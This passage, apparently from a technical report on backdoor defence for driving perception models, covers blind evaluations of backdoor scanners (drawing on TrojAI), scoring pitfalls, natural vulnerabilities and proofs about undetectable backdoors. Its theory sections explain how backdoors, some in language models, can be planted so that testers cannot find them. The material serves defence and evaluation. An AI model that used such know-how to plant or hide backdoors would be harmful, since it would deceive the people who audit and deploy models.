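A company can run every check described so far without knowing how many backdoors its validators would miss. Published detection rates are only a rough guide, because they come from other models and triggers, and often from the people who developed the detection method. To measure its own rates, the company can run a blind evaluation, in which one team prepares a mix of clean and backdoored research models and the validators examine them without knowing which is which.

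### A blind evaluation

The preparation team should not include anyone who designs or runs the checks. It can proceed as follows:

1. Train sound and backdoored models in matched pairs, with the same design, training schedule and amount of data, and with similar clean mAP.
2. Add decoys, such as sound models that engineers have compressed to fit a smaller processor.
3. Give all files neutral names and dates, and keep the list of backdoored models secret.
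4. Hand over each model with the material that a supplier would deliver, which may include the training data or only the weights.
5. Collect a written verdict on every model before revealing the list, then count missed backdoors and false alarms separately.

Matching the backdoored and sound models on factors such as training time prevents a check from succeeding for the wrong reason. If the backdoored models had all trained for longer, a program could get a perfect score by detecting the effects of the extra training. The validators also shouldn't know how many models have backdoors, because people who expect half may keep looking until half seem suspicious.

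The research models and their poisoned data must stay out of production. They belong on separate machines that cannot send software to vehicles, and the release system should reject any file whose hash is on the list of research models.

Suppose the evaluation has 50 backdoored and 50 sound models, and the validators catch 47 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flag 3 of the sound ones. The measured detection rate is 94% and the measured false-alarm rate is 6%, but the true detection rate could be from 83% to 99%, and the true false-alarm rate from 1% to 17%. At two days of training per model, even this small evaluation takes 200 machine-days.

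### TrojAI's hidden test sets

The TrojAI programme ran blind evaluations of this kind from 2020 to 2024. Reese and colleagues report that its organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks that included image classification, object detection, text analysis and malware detection. Each round covered one kind of task and usually had three sets of models. For the object-detection round of February 2023, the organisers published 121 training models with labels showing which had backdoors. They kept 185 more hidden as a test set and a further 180 hidden as a holdout set.

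The competing teams developed scanners, which are programs that look for backdoors, and NIST ran them on machines without network access. A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, and a public leaderboard showed its score on the test set. Because repeated scores can reveal what a test set contains, the organisers used the holdout to check whether teams had adapted their scanners to the test set.

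Teams never received the hidden models, partly because a person might have solved cases by hand. That was sensible for a programme meant to produce automatic tools, but a company wants to know how well its whole process works, so it should let its validators use their judgement as they normally would.

The published reference models helped considerably. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which trains a simple classifier on the weights of such models, evaluates its method only on TrojAI rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture. Someone who buys a single detector gets no such set. TrojAI made later rounds more realistic by publishing fewer models, in some cases one clean and one backdoored.

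The labels that mark test models as clean or poisoned can be wrong. In the March 2021 round, some models labeled clean turned out to be poisoned. The preparation team should therefore measure the attack success rate (ASR) of each planted backdoor and run the same triggers on the models labeled clean.

### Choosing a score

TrojAI first ranked scanners by cross-entropy. A scanner estimates the probability p that each model has a backdoor. The penalty is −ln p if the model has one and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the score is the average penalty. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of about 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that. Confident errors get large penalties. For a model without a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3 if p is 0.9 and 6.9 if p is 0.999.

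Teams soon worked hard on adjusting their probabilities. In a round on classifiers of malicious PDF files, one team submitted a scanner that output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. Its cross-entropy of 0.147 was the best of the round. Another scanner from the same team was better at ranking backdoored models above sound ones, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The organisers eventually made AUC the main score.

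Another weakness of AUC is that it summarises performance over all thresholds, whereas a company deciding whether to accept a model will use only one. The validators should set that threshold before the blind evaluation and report the misses and false alarms it produces.

### Scores that don't carry over

Some scanners overfit the published training models. In the image-classification round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout. The team's next version did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to reach the target. Scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout, so there was little sign that teams had exploited the leaderboard.

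Scanners from one round could do poorly on another even when the task stayed the same. Reese and colleagues took scanners from three image-classification rounds and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's scanners did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's scanners carried over better with each round, so this weakness is not inevitable.

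Moving scanners to a new domain usually required substantial new work, and success in one domain did not guarantee success in another. The Perspecta team's better scanners had an average AUC of 0.95 for PDF malware classifiers and 0.998 for Android ones, but 0.72 for Windows ones. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following language models, the submitted scanners had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1, which is worse than they would have gotten by answering 0.5 every time.

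A scanner's good score on photographs is therefore weak evidence that it will work on LiDAR. A company should also repeat the blind evaluation when it adopts a new detector design or sensor, and keep its scanners working. When the TrojAI analysts tried to run older scanners on newer models, the scanners couldn't load the files because a software library had changed.

### Combining several scanners

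Two TrojAI studies tested whether several scanners together do better than one. Each used the scanners' outputs on the test set to train a program that combines them, then measured the result on the holdout. The first used penalised linear regression and a support vector machine, two standard ways of weighting several inputs. The second used random forests, which average many small decision trees. The table shows cross-entropy on the holdout, where lower is better.

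| Round | Best single scanner | Linear regression | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 | – |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.148 |
| Sentiment of texts, April 2021 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.203 |
| Names in texts, May 2021 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 | – |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 | – |

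Over the nine rounds in the first study, a combination of scanners beat the best single scanner on the holdout five times and lost four. The comparison slightly favours the single scanners, because the best one was chosen by its holdout score. Still, two of the combinations in the table did worse than always answering 0.5, probably because the combining program had learned peculiarities of the test models.

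The random forests did better, and combining scanners that worked differently helped. For the December 2020 round, forests that used scanners from only one team scored between 0.233 and 0.380. A forest with five scanners from three teams scored better, at 0.149, almost the same as one with all 17. A company should therefore prefer a few methods with different assumptions to many versions of the same method. It also needs to test the combination on fresh models that weren't used to train it.

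### Which models and settings cause errors

An average detection rate can hide large differences between models. For the object-detection round of August 2022, Reese and colleagues analysed 70 of the better submissions from ten teams. The architecture of the object detector made almost no difference, but other properties did:

| Property of the object detector | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Trained for fewer than 4 epochs (passes through the data) | 94% |
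| Trained for 4 or more | 75% |
| Trained without random changes of brightness and colour | 95% |
| Trained with them | 79% |
| Backdoor causes misclassification | 67% |
| Other backdoors | about 93% |

(The last figure follows from the published averages and counts.)

The gap between kinds of backdoor matters most to a tester, because the overall rate of about 80% for backdoored models isn't accurate for either kind. The other differences may be partly due to properties that happened to occur together. But driving detectors usually train for many epochs with varied brightness, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

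No evaluation can cover all such properties. For one image-classification round, the analysts estimated that the properties they studied allowed about 900 million different models, and they had about 300 of them. Even these fairly simple models each took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful processor.

A scanner's error rate also depends on its own settings. The analysts retrained one team's scanner with 128 values of a single setting, ran each version on 119 models, and repeated this for other settings. The scanner gave 158 wrong verdicts out of 15,232 (1%) when one setting was varied and 3,135 (21%) when another was. The report describes this as an object-detection test, but the names of the attacks match the PDF malware round, so the figures probably belong there. Validators should therefore freeze the settings before the evaluation, because the measured rates no longer apply if an influential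 setting is changed later.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker doesn't need a backdoor that works every time. If a trigger at a junction hides a pedestrian from 30% of passing cars, 100 cars will produce about 30 failures. But a scan may miss this backdoor because its success rate is too low. ODSCAN's threshold, for example, is 60%.

TrojAI's results don't show a simple relation between a backdoor's strength and how easy it is to detect. In the August 2022 object-detection round, scanners' verdicts were correct for 88% of backdoored models with higher mAP on triggered images and 75% of those with lower mAP. This mAP presumably counts the attacker's intended output as correct, so weaker backdoors were harder to find. In February 2023 the relation reversed, and verdicts were correct for 72% of the models with higher mAP and 91% of those with lower mAP. In a later round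 on game-playing agents, scanners did slightly worse on backdoors that always worked (85% against 89%).

Object-detection rounds also excluded backdoors that worked less than 90% of the time, so they provide little evidence of how well the checks detect very weak ones. A company's blind evaluation should include backdoors that work perhaps 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, and report the detection rate for each group.

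### What a driving benchmark would have to add

The TrojAI data closest to driving is mainly traffic signs pasted onto pictures of streets. A benchmark for driving perception would need real camera, LiDAR and radar recordings, with their noise, gaps and calibration errors. It would need whole sequences to cover triggers that depend on movement. It would also need synchronised data from several sensors, with backdoors that respond to one sensor or only to a combination.

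It would also need physical triggers. The organisers could film each trigger and its control object once, at many distances and in different light, and use the recordings to test every model. They should score edited triggers separately.

The benchmark should also withhold whole families of triggers. If validators have practised on red and blue squares, a green square tests very little. Validators could develop their checks on five of the six kinds of trigger in the coverage table, then face the sixth in the blind evaluation. The organisers can repeat this with a different kind withheld each time, provided that validators start each round from checks developed without it.

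Suppose the validators catch 47 of 50 backdoors from the five familiar families and 4 of 10 from the withheld one. The combined rate is 85%, but the 40% rate on the withheld family is a better guide to how they would do against a new kind of attack. With only ten models, the true rate for that family could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. All ten also share one kind of trigger, so the result for another new family could be quite different. Adding more families would therefore help more than adding more models from this one.

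### Natural vulnerabilities

Some false alarms in a blind evaluation will point to real faults, namely accidental shortcuts that respond to a trigger much as a backdoor does. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives an example from a publicly available, normally trained image classifier. The researchers found a trigger that made it label all the tested cats as birds.

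Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural vulnerabilities. To find possible cases, they looked for sound models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged, counting only each team's best scanner. Over 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 sound models (7%) met this criterion. In the August 2022 object-detection round, 8 of 72 did.

These models are only candidates, because the scanners may share a weakness. In several rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training than other sound models. This training uses deliberately disturbed inputs to make a model harder to fool. In one text round, half of the candidates came from a single dataset out of 11. Neither pattern held in every round, but a company that uses adversarial training should include adversarially trained sound models in the blind evaluation.

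The analysts also searched for patches that would fool clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches often fooled both kinds. When patches covered only 5% to 15% of the sign, success rates were still broadly similar, but only backdoored models had a group of patches with very high rates. At least for these classifiers, a small patch that nearly always works is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than a large one that often works.

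### Why a hit doesn't reveal intent

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as an extra input feature that has a misleading correlation with a label. An accidental shortcut has the same form. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that analyse program code, distinguishes the two by whether an attacker implanted the association on purpose or the model learned it from clean but biased data.

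Suppose a detector misses pedestrians next to yellow skips. Annotators on one route may have left out people who were partly hidden behind skips, or an attacker may have deleted the bounding boxes for those same people. If the resulting training files are identical, nobody can determine which happened by examining the model. Provenance records might help, for example if they show that someone removed the boxes after the labels had passed review.

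A dangerous hit needs fixing whether the weakness was planted or accidental. Anyone who discovers an accidental weakness can exploit it by putting a yellow skip beside a crossing, without access to the training data. Other detectors may share the weakness, particularly if they were trained on the same public dataset, but that doesn't make it safer. The developers should correct the labels, add examples of pedestrians next to skips, retrain, and repeat the test that exposed the fault. Intent still matters to the security team, because a supplier who planted one backdoor may have tampered with other deliveries.

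The blind evaluation should therefore record, for each alarm, whether the preparation team had planted a backdoor and whether the validators could demonstrate a dangerous failure in new scenes. If no backdoor was planted, the alarm counts as a detection error, but it may still be a valuable finding if the validators demonstrated such a failure.

### What an alarm or a pass is worth

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows the real figure for driving models, so take 1% as an illustration, with a scan that catches 94% of backdoors and wrongly flags 6% of sound models. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

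| | Backdoored | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 94 | 594 |
| Pass | 6 | 9,306 |

Only 94 of the 688 alarms, about 14%, are true. In an evaluation where half of the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 94% of the same scan's alarms would be true. A small evaluation also makes the share of true alarms uncertain. If the 6% false-alarm rate came from 3 false alarms among 50 sound models, that share could be anywhere from about 5% to 43%, even if the other two figures were exact.

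A second scan of the flagged models would raise the share to about 71% if it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent. But the same natural vulnerability may well cause false alarms in both scans. If the second scan repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the share would be only about 23%.

Passing the scan lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.06%, because 6 of the 9,312 models that pass have one. This assumes that the scan catches 94% of all backdoors, including kinds that were not in the evaluation.

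Suppose instead that the scan cannot detect 30% of backdoors. Of the 100 backdoored models, 30 always pass, and so do 6% of the other 70, about 34 in total. The probability that a model that passes has a backdoor is then 34 / 9,340, or about 0.37%, nearly six times as high as before. Raising the scan's detection rate from 94% to 99% on the kinds of backdoor it can detect would lower this only to 0.33%. Extending the scan to new kinds of trigger would help far more. However, a blind evaluation can't measure the 30%, because the preparation team can only plant backdoors that somebody has thought of.

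## What can be proved about unknown triggers

A mathematical proof, unlike a blind evaluation, can cover triggers that nobody has imagined. Researchers have proved that testers cannot detect certain backdoors and that testers can reconstruct or neutralise others. Whether a result applies to a given model depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what the tester can see. Most also require conditions that a driving detector doesn't meet.

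### The number of possible triggers

A patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each in one of eight colours, has 8^400 ≈ 10^361 possible forms. A machine testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^35. The 10^361 figure covers only one patch size in one position, and excludes triggers that are objects, materials or movements.

A tester doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, but a random patch is still very unlikely to activate the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor responds to any 400-pixel patch that differs from the trigger in at most 40 pixels. About 10^89 patches then work, but a random patch has only a 1 in 10^272 chance of being one of them.

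Trigger inversion avoids searching every possible trigger by making assumptions, mainly that the model responds smoothly as a pattern gets closer to the trigger. Suppose the trigger has 400 pixels, each in one of eight colours, and a pedestrian's detection score drops a little for every pixel that has the right colour. The tester can then try all eight colours on one pixel at a time, keep the one that lowers the score most, and recover the whole pattern in 400 × 8 = 3,200 trials. If the score doesn't change until all 400 pixels are right, the tester learns nothing from these trials.

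| Assumption | What it saves | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is a small patch | The program varies a few hundred pixels instead of the whole image | Filters, large objects, arrangements, movements |
| One class turns into one other class | 110 searches for ten classes and the background, instead of 11^11 ≈ 285 billion ways to reassign them | Scene-wide corruption, several effects at once |
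| The model responds smoothly | Thousands of guided steps instead of blind trials | Triggers that have no effect until they are complete |

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that some such assumption is unavoidable. To show why, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" for pictures of other things if they contained a hat. A tennis ball has a similar effect on models trained on the original data, because of what the pictures labelled "tennis ball" look like. The data alone therefore gives no basis for treating the hat as a less legitimate feature than whiskers.

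The researchers assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's output most. This is sensible because an attacker could use any stronger feature, so the tester would want to know about it anyway. Measuring a feature's strength directly takes a lot of computation. To illustrate the idea on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, and their practical method uses an approximation.

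### What a negative search result means

A search that finds nothing is a proof only if it rules out every trigger of a defined kind. A gradient-based search that runs for a fixed number of steps can miss a trigger that meets all its assumptions. Finding nothing is then only evidence that no such trigger exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds planted triggers of the same kind.

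Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, came close to a real proof for very small networks. One of their examples recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels and has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. They asked whether any patch of a given size, in the same position on every image, could make the network answer "0" at least 90% of the time. The procedure works as follows:

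1. Draw five test images at random.
2. Calculate which outputs the network can produce for any possible patch, and try to prove that no single patch works on all five images.
3. Repeat with new draws and count how often the proof succeeds.

If a patch with a 90% success rate existed, it would work on all five images in at least 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the draws, so the proof could succeed in at most 41% of them. If the proof succeeds clearly more often than that, the tester can conclude that no such patch exists, with a small chance of error set beforehand (1% in the example). The test needed 95 draws for the digit 0 and 188 for the hardest digit.

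The guarantee doesn't cover a patch that works 80% of the time, a larger patch, or a trigger that changes with the image. Pham and Sun also found natural vulnerabilities (working triggers) in some networks that nobody had tampered with.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes formal verification as currently unscalable to large models, and driving detectors have millions of weights. There is probably no general shortcut. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyses the problem of deciding whether some patch forces a chosen class on every image that carries it. Even when the patch's region is fixed, this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe to be harder than NP. A method that solved it quickly for every network would prove that P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, so the networks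 that people actually train may be easier.

Without any assumptions about the clean data or the attacker, detection is impossible in practice, even with the training data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that has to work for every kind of clean data and every attacker. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean examples, and the paper assumes that clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap. For images like those in the LISA traffic sign collection, a 10% error rate would still require at least 10^369,904 training images.

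That number is so extreme because the theorem treats every possible image as a separate symbol, unrelated to the others, whereas real detection methods assume that similar images mean similar things. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but conclude that a detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, even if its designers don't state it.

Testers should name the kind of trigger they searched for, because "no backdoor found" is too broad. They could write, for example, "In 110 searches, the program found no square patch up to 10% of the image width that changed one class into another on at least 12 of 20 images. In our blind evaluation, it found 47 of 50 such patches."

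### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would escape any search a tester could feasibly run. In the paper's setting, a dishonest supplier trains a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the supplier flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the supplier's model from one that an honest supplier trained in the prescribed way. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

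A backdoor can be undetectable to a program with black-box access or, which is a stronger property, even to one with white-box access.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Any | Two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or for the other kind of network, sparse PCA is |
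| What the attacker alters | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |

One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The lattice problems are geometric puzzles used as the basis for encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

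Despite its name, the black-box result holds even for programs that can read the altered model's weights. Without the key, no efficient program can find a single input on which the altered model and the original differ. A weight audit might still reveal that somebody has added something, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the addition from such an audit. But the audit wouldn't produce a working trigger.

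Even a complete test log therefore can't rule out such a backdoor. Suppose the log contains a billion inputs with the model's answers, and the tester chose each input after studying the earlier answers. The original model would almost certainly have given the same answers, so the log is about equally likely with and without the backdoor. If the tester thought beforehand that the chance of such a backdoor was 1%, it should still be about 1% afterwards. The log remains good evidence against other backdoors and ordinary faults.

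### How far the theorems reach into driving

The white-box result covers networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Developers train nearly all of a driving detector's layers, often for weeks, and the theorem does not establish whether the backdoor would survive that training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

It still matters in practice for outsourced training. The attacker uses the right data and the right program and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the contractor ran the prescribed program does not rule out a backdoor. The company also has to supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with other parties. This helps only if the company is just renting computing power. If the contractor also designs the training method, the company has no prescribed program to check against.

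Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent leaves completely unchanged, so further training wouldn't remove a backdoor from it. (A tester should notice that, because fine-tuning normally changes a network.)

The theorems also concern exact digital inputs, whereas a roadside trigger reaches the model through a lens, in changing light and with sensor noise. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a variant that tolerates some disturbance, but a sign would have to tolerate far more to work at 30 metres in the rain.

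*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and must compress the input. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely beat chance at telling whether a network has a backdoor. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, the tester's best guess would be right roughly 50.5% of the time, ignoring the constants and logarithms in the formula.

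Their backdoor, however, lets the attacker find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is not the same as hiding a chosen pedestrian. Bogdanov and colleagues also note a weakness in the older white-box result based on lattice problems: somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the attacker's. The key therefore gives the attacker little extra power, although the tester still can't prove that the key exists. They cite another 2026 paper with an undetectability result for pre-trained image classifiers, so the gap to practical models may be narrowing.

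### Obfuscated networks

Suppliers sometimes want to hide how their model works, to protect trade secrets or private training data. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can make sense of its code. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that a supplier who trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it can include a backdoor that is undetectable even to a tester with the full weights. Even someone who has seen other triggered inputs can't make a new one.

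The proof relies on one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation that makes any two programs of the same size and function look alike to every efficient observer. Existing candidate methods for this obfuscation are far too slow for a neural network of useful size, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

The theorem compares two obfuscated models, one sound and one backdoored. If a tester can't understand either, it isn't surprising that they look the same. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary weight files. For a buyer, the result is mainly a reason not to accept a model that the supplier has deliberately made unreadable, since white-box access to it may be little more useful than black-box access.

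### Backdoors that enter through poisoned labels

These theorems apply to attackers who control the finished model or the random numbers used in its training. An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (October 2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger rule planted only through poisoned labels can't stay secret from a defender who has enough examples of it.

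The trigger rule V assigns 1 to every input that should activate the backdoor and 0 to every other input. The argument is short:

1. The attacker has m inputs labelled according to V and trains the model on them. Nothing else in the training depends on V.
2. Suppose the attack succeeds. On new inputs from the same source, the model then misbehaves when V is 1 and works normally when V is 0, with few errors.
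3. Watching whether the model misbehaves is therefore a good way to predict V. In other words, the training procedure has learned V from m labelled examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and will typically get an equally good copy of the rule.

For example, suppose the backdoor fails to activate on 5% of triggered inputs and activates by mistake on 2% of the others. If half of the inputs are triggered, the attacker's model predicts V with 3.5% error, and the defender can expect about the same error. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key influences the model only through the labels.

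It follows that an attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, the rule depended on the number in one secret position. In the hard case, it combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the results were:

| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
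|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The models had memorised most of the training examples for the hard rule (82–87% accuracy), but that didn't help them with new ones.

### What the defender needs for Kaneko's result

The theorem doesn't cover how the defender gets the examples. A tester who has hundreds of recordings known to activate the backdoor no longer has an unknown trigger. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is therefore more useful after an incident, as is BEAGLE, which also starts from triggered images. A company could then hope to learn the rule well enough to recognise new versions of the trigger, instead of blocking each one separately.

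Kaneko measured how hard it is to get the examples without knowing the rule, using a backdoor that activated only if a text contained all of k secret strings. Kaneko used a trigger inversion method to propose likely inputs, then ran the backdoored model on them to see which activated the backdoor. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The red-car backdoor has only two conditions, but searching over street images is much harder than searching over short strings.

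The theorem doesn't cover attacks that change the weights directly, tamper with random numbers, or use training images that the attacker has specially computed. It also requires the poisoned examples to come from the same source as the inputs that later activate the backdoor. *MIRAGE* seems to break this condition, because its trigger appears on cars in training and on pedestrians and cyclists in the attack.

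An attack that the theorem doesn't cover may still be detectable. The theorem also doesn't cover the seven vision-language models that Dabholkar and colleagues edited directly, but their AI agent flagged all seven.

The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it should apply to image models too. The experiments don't show how many examples a detector would need, or whether the defender's copy would be as good when the trigger is a real object seen from many angles.

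### Flagging a trigger when it appears

A tester could also check each input as it arrives, without judging the model as a whole. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker starts with a sound classifier, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and may change the classifier's answers on that input and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the sound classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and must decide which pair it has.

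With unlimited computing power, the defender's lowest achievable chance of error is within a constant factor of d × ε, and never more than one half. Here ε is the fraction of answers the attacker changes, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. If d is a million and the attacker changes one answer in a billion, the defender is wrong around 0.1% of the time. If the attacker changes one in a million, the defender may do no better than guessing.

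To check a suspicious input, the defender collects the suspect model's answers on random inputs, nearly all of which the model answers correctly even if it has a backdoor. From these answers, the defender predicts what the answer to the suspicious input should be. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the model's actual answer.

Efficient defences exist for simple classifiers such as small decision trees. For programs in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, again assuming strong obfuscation. They also assume that the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely would win too easily. This limits how far their results apply in practice, since a real attacker does choose the trigger.

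### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that neutralises a backdoor without finding it, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you haven't seen. The idea for the method comes from programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = 67. The answers add to 112, or 12 modulo 100. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), which is worse than asking once. But the user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance that the correct answer lacks a majority is about 1%, even if the program always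 gets 7 + 5 wrong when asked directly.

For a model that estimates a quantity, the tester can do something similar if the true answer is nearly a linear function of the input:

1. Choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest. The selection has to make each of them, taken alone, look like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers to these two inputs only.
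3. Extend the line through the two answers to the input of interest.
4. Repeat with other pairs and take the median.

The attacker can corrupt the model's answer to any particular input, but corrupting its answers to most random inputs would ruin its average accuracy, which the tester can measure. A final answer computed from the answers to random inputs is therefore nearly the same with or without a backdoor. The tester can compute it by querying the model, without access to the weights.

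For the proofs to apply to a perception task, the model must be accurate on average, the tester must know the distribution of inputs well enough to draw suitable random ones, and the correct answers must follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear function or a polynomial, and yes-or-no functions dominated by a few simple components, such as shallow decision trees.

Pedestrian detection fails the last two. An image halfway between a street with a pedestrian and an empty street shows a half-transparent pedestrian, which is not an ordinary street scene. There is also no reason for the correct answer to lie halfway between the answers for the two original images. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. For a grey image of 640 by 480 pixels, the model's error on most inputs would have to be about six million times smaller than the final error the tester will accept.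 If the tester will accept a final error of one metre in a distance estimate, the model would need to be accurate to within 0.16 micrometres on most inputs.

The method is more plausible for small modules that take a few numbers as input, such as one that predicts a car's position half a second ahead from its current position and velocity. But a company can often write such a simple formula itself and avoid the supplier's model.

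An older technique, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over many slightly disturbed copies of an input. It prevents an attacker from flipping the answer only if the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the disturbance. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls the model can also make it wrong on a chosen input and everything near it, so the average is wrong too.

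### What is provable for each route

| Attacker's route | Tester's access | What is provable |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to any finished model | Queries; weights don't help find a trigger | No efficient tester can find an input that reveals the change, if one-way functions exist (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) |
| Tampered random numbers, one hidden layer of random features | Weights and training data | No efficient tester can detect the backdoor, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) |
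| Tampered random first layer, many later layers | Weights | Even unlimited computing power barely beats guessing; the backdoor makes very different inputs look alike (Bogdanov and colleagues) |
| Any training method, then obfuscation | Obfuscated weights | No efficient tester can detect the backdoor, if strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist (Kalavasis and colleagues) |
| Poisoned labels only | Weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger rule as the attacker used | The tester can learn the rule (Kaneko) |
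| Free choice of the altered model, random trigger | Weights and one suspicious input | The tester can flag the trigger for simple classifiers, but not efficiently for programs in general (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Any | Queries and a known input distribution | The tester can neutralise the backdoor if the correct answers follow a simple pattern (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) |
| Any | Weights of a very small network | The tester can rule out patches of one size above a set success rate, with a small statistical error (Pham and Sun) |

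A full-size detector trained on poisoned recordings with correct labels, as in *MIRAGE*, doesn't meet the conditions in any of these rows. Nobody has proved whether testers can find a backdoor in such a detector, so the detection rates from a blind evaluation are the best available evidence.

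## Deciding on release and monitoring the model on the road

No test or theorem can rule out every backdoor in a full-size detector, so a company has to decide on release with incomplete evidence. It can justify the decision in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Once the model is on the road, run-time checks and recordings from the fleet may expose a trigger that the tests missed. However, TRACE and ODPure, two published run-time methods for object detectors, are probably too slow to protect a moving car.

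### The safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The UN's new rules for automated driving require a safety case, which an approval authority or designated assessor reviews, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington.

The claim should name the triggers, and the entries around it should state the sensors and the tester's access. For a pedestrian detector, the backdoor part of the safety case might look like this:

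| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | None of 12 listed triggers makes the detector lose a pedestrian in more than 9% of encounters (95% confidence) |
| Model | Version number and hash of the weight file that goes into the car |
| Sensors | Front cameras, with the car's own lenses and image processing |
| Tester's access | Weights and driving data, but not the backbone's training data |
| Evidence | No losses in 60 pairs of approaches per trigger; no working patch in 110 searches; no poisoned frame in a relabelled sample of 3,000; in a blind evaluation, the checks caught 47 of 50 familiar backdoors and 4 of 10 from a withheld family |
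| Known gaps | Triggers that are movements; triggers that need three or more conditions; poisoned images in the backbone's training data |
| Other protection | Automatic braking from a separate LiDAR system |
| Gaps accepted by | Head of vehicle safety, by name, until the next model version and for at most 12 months |

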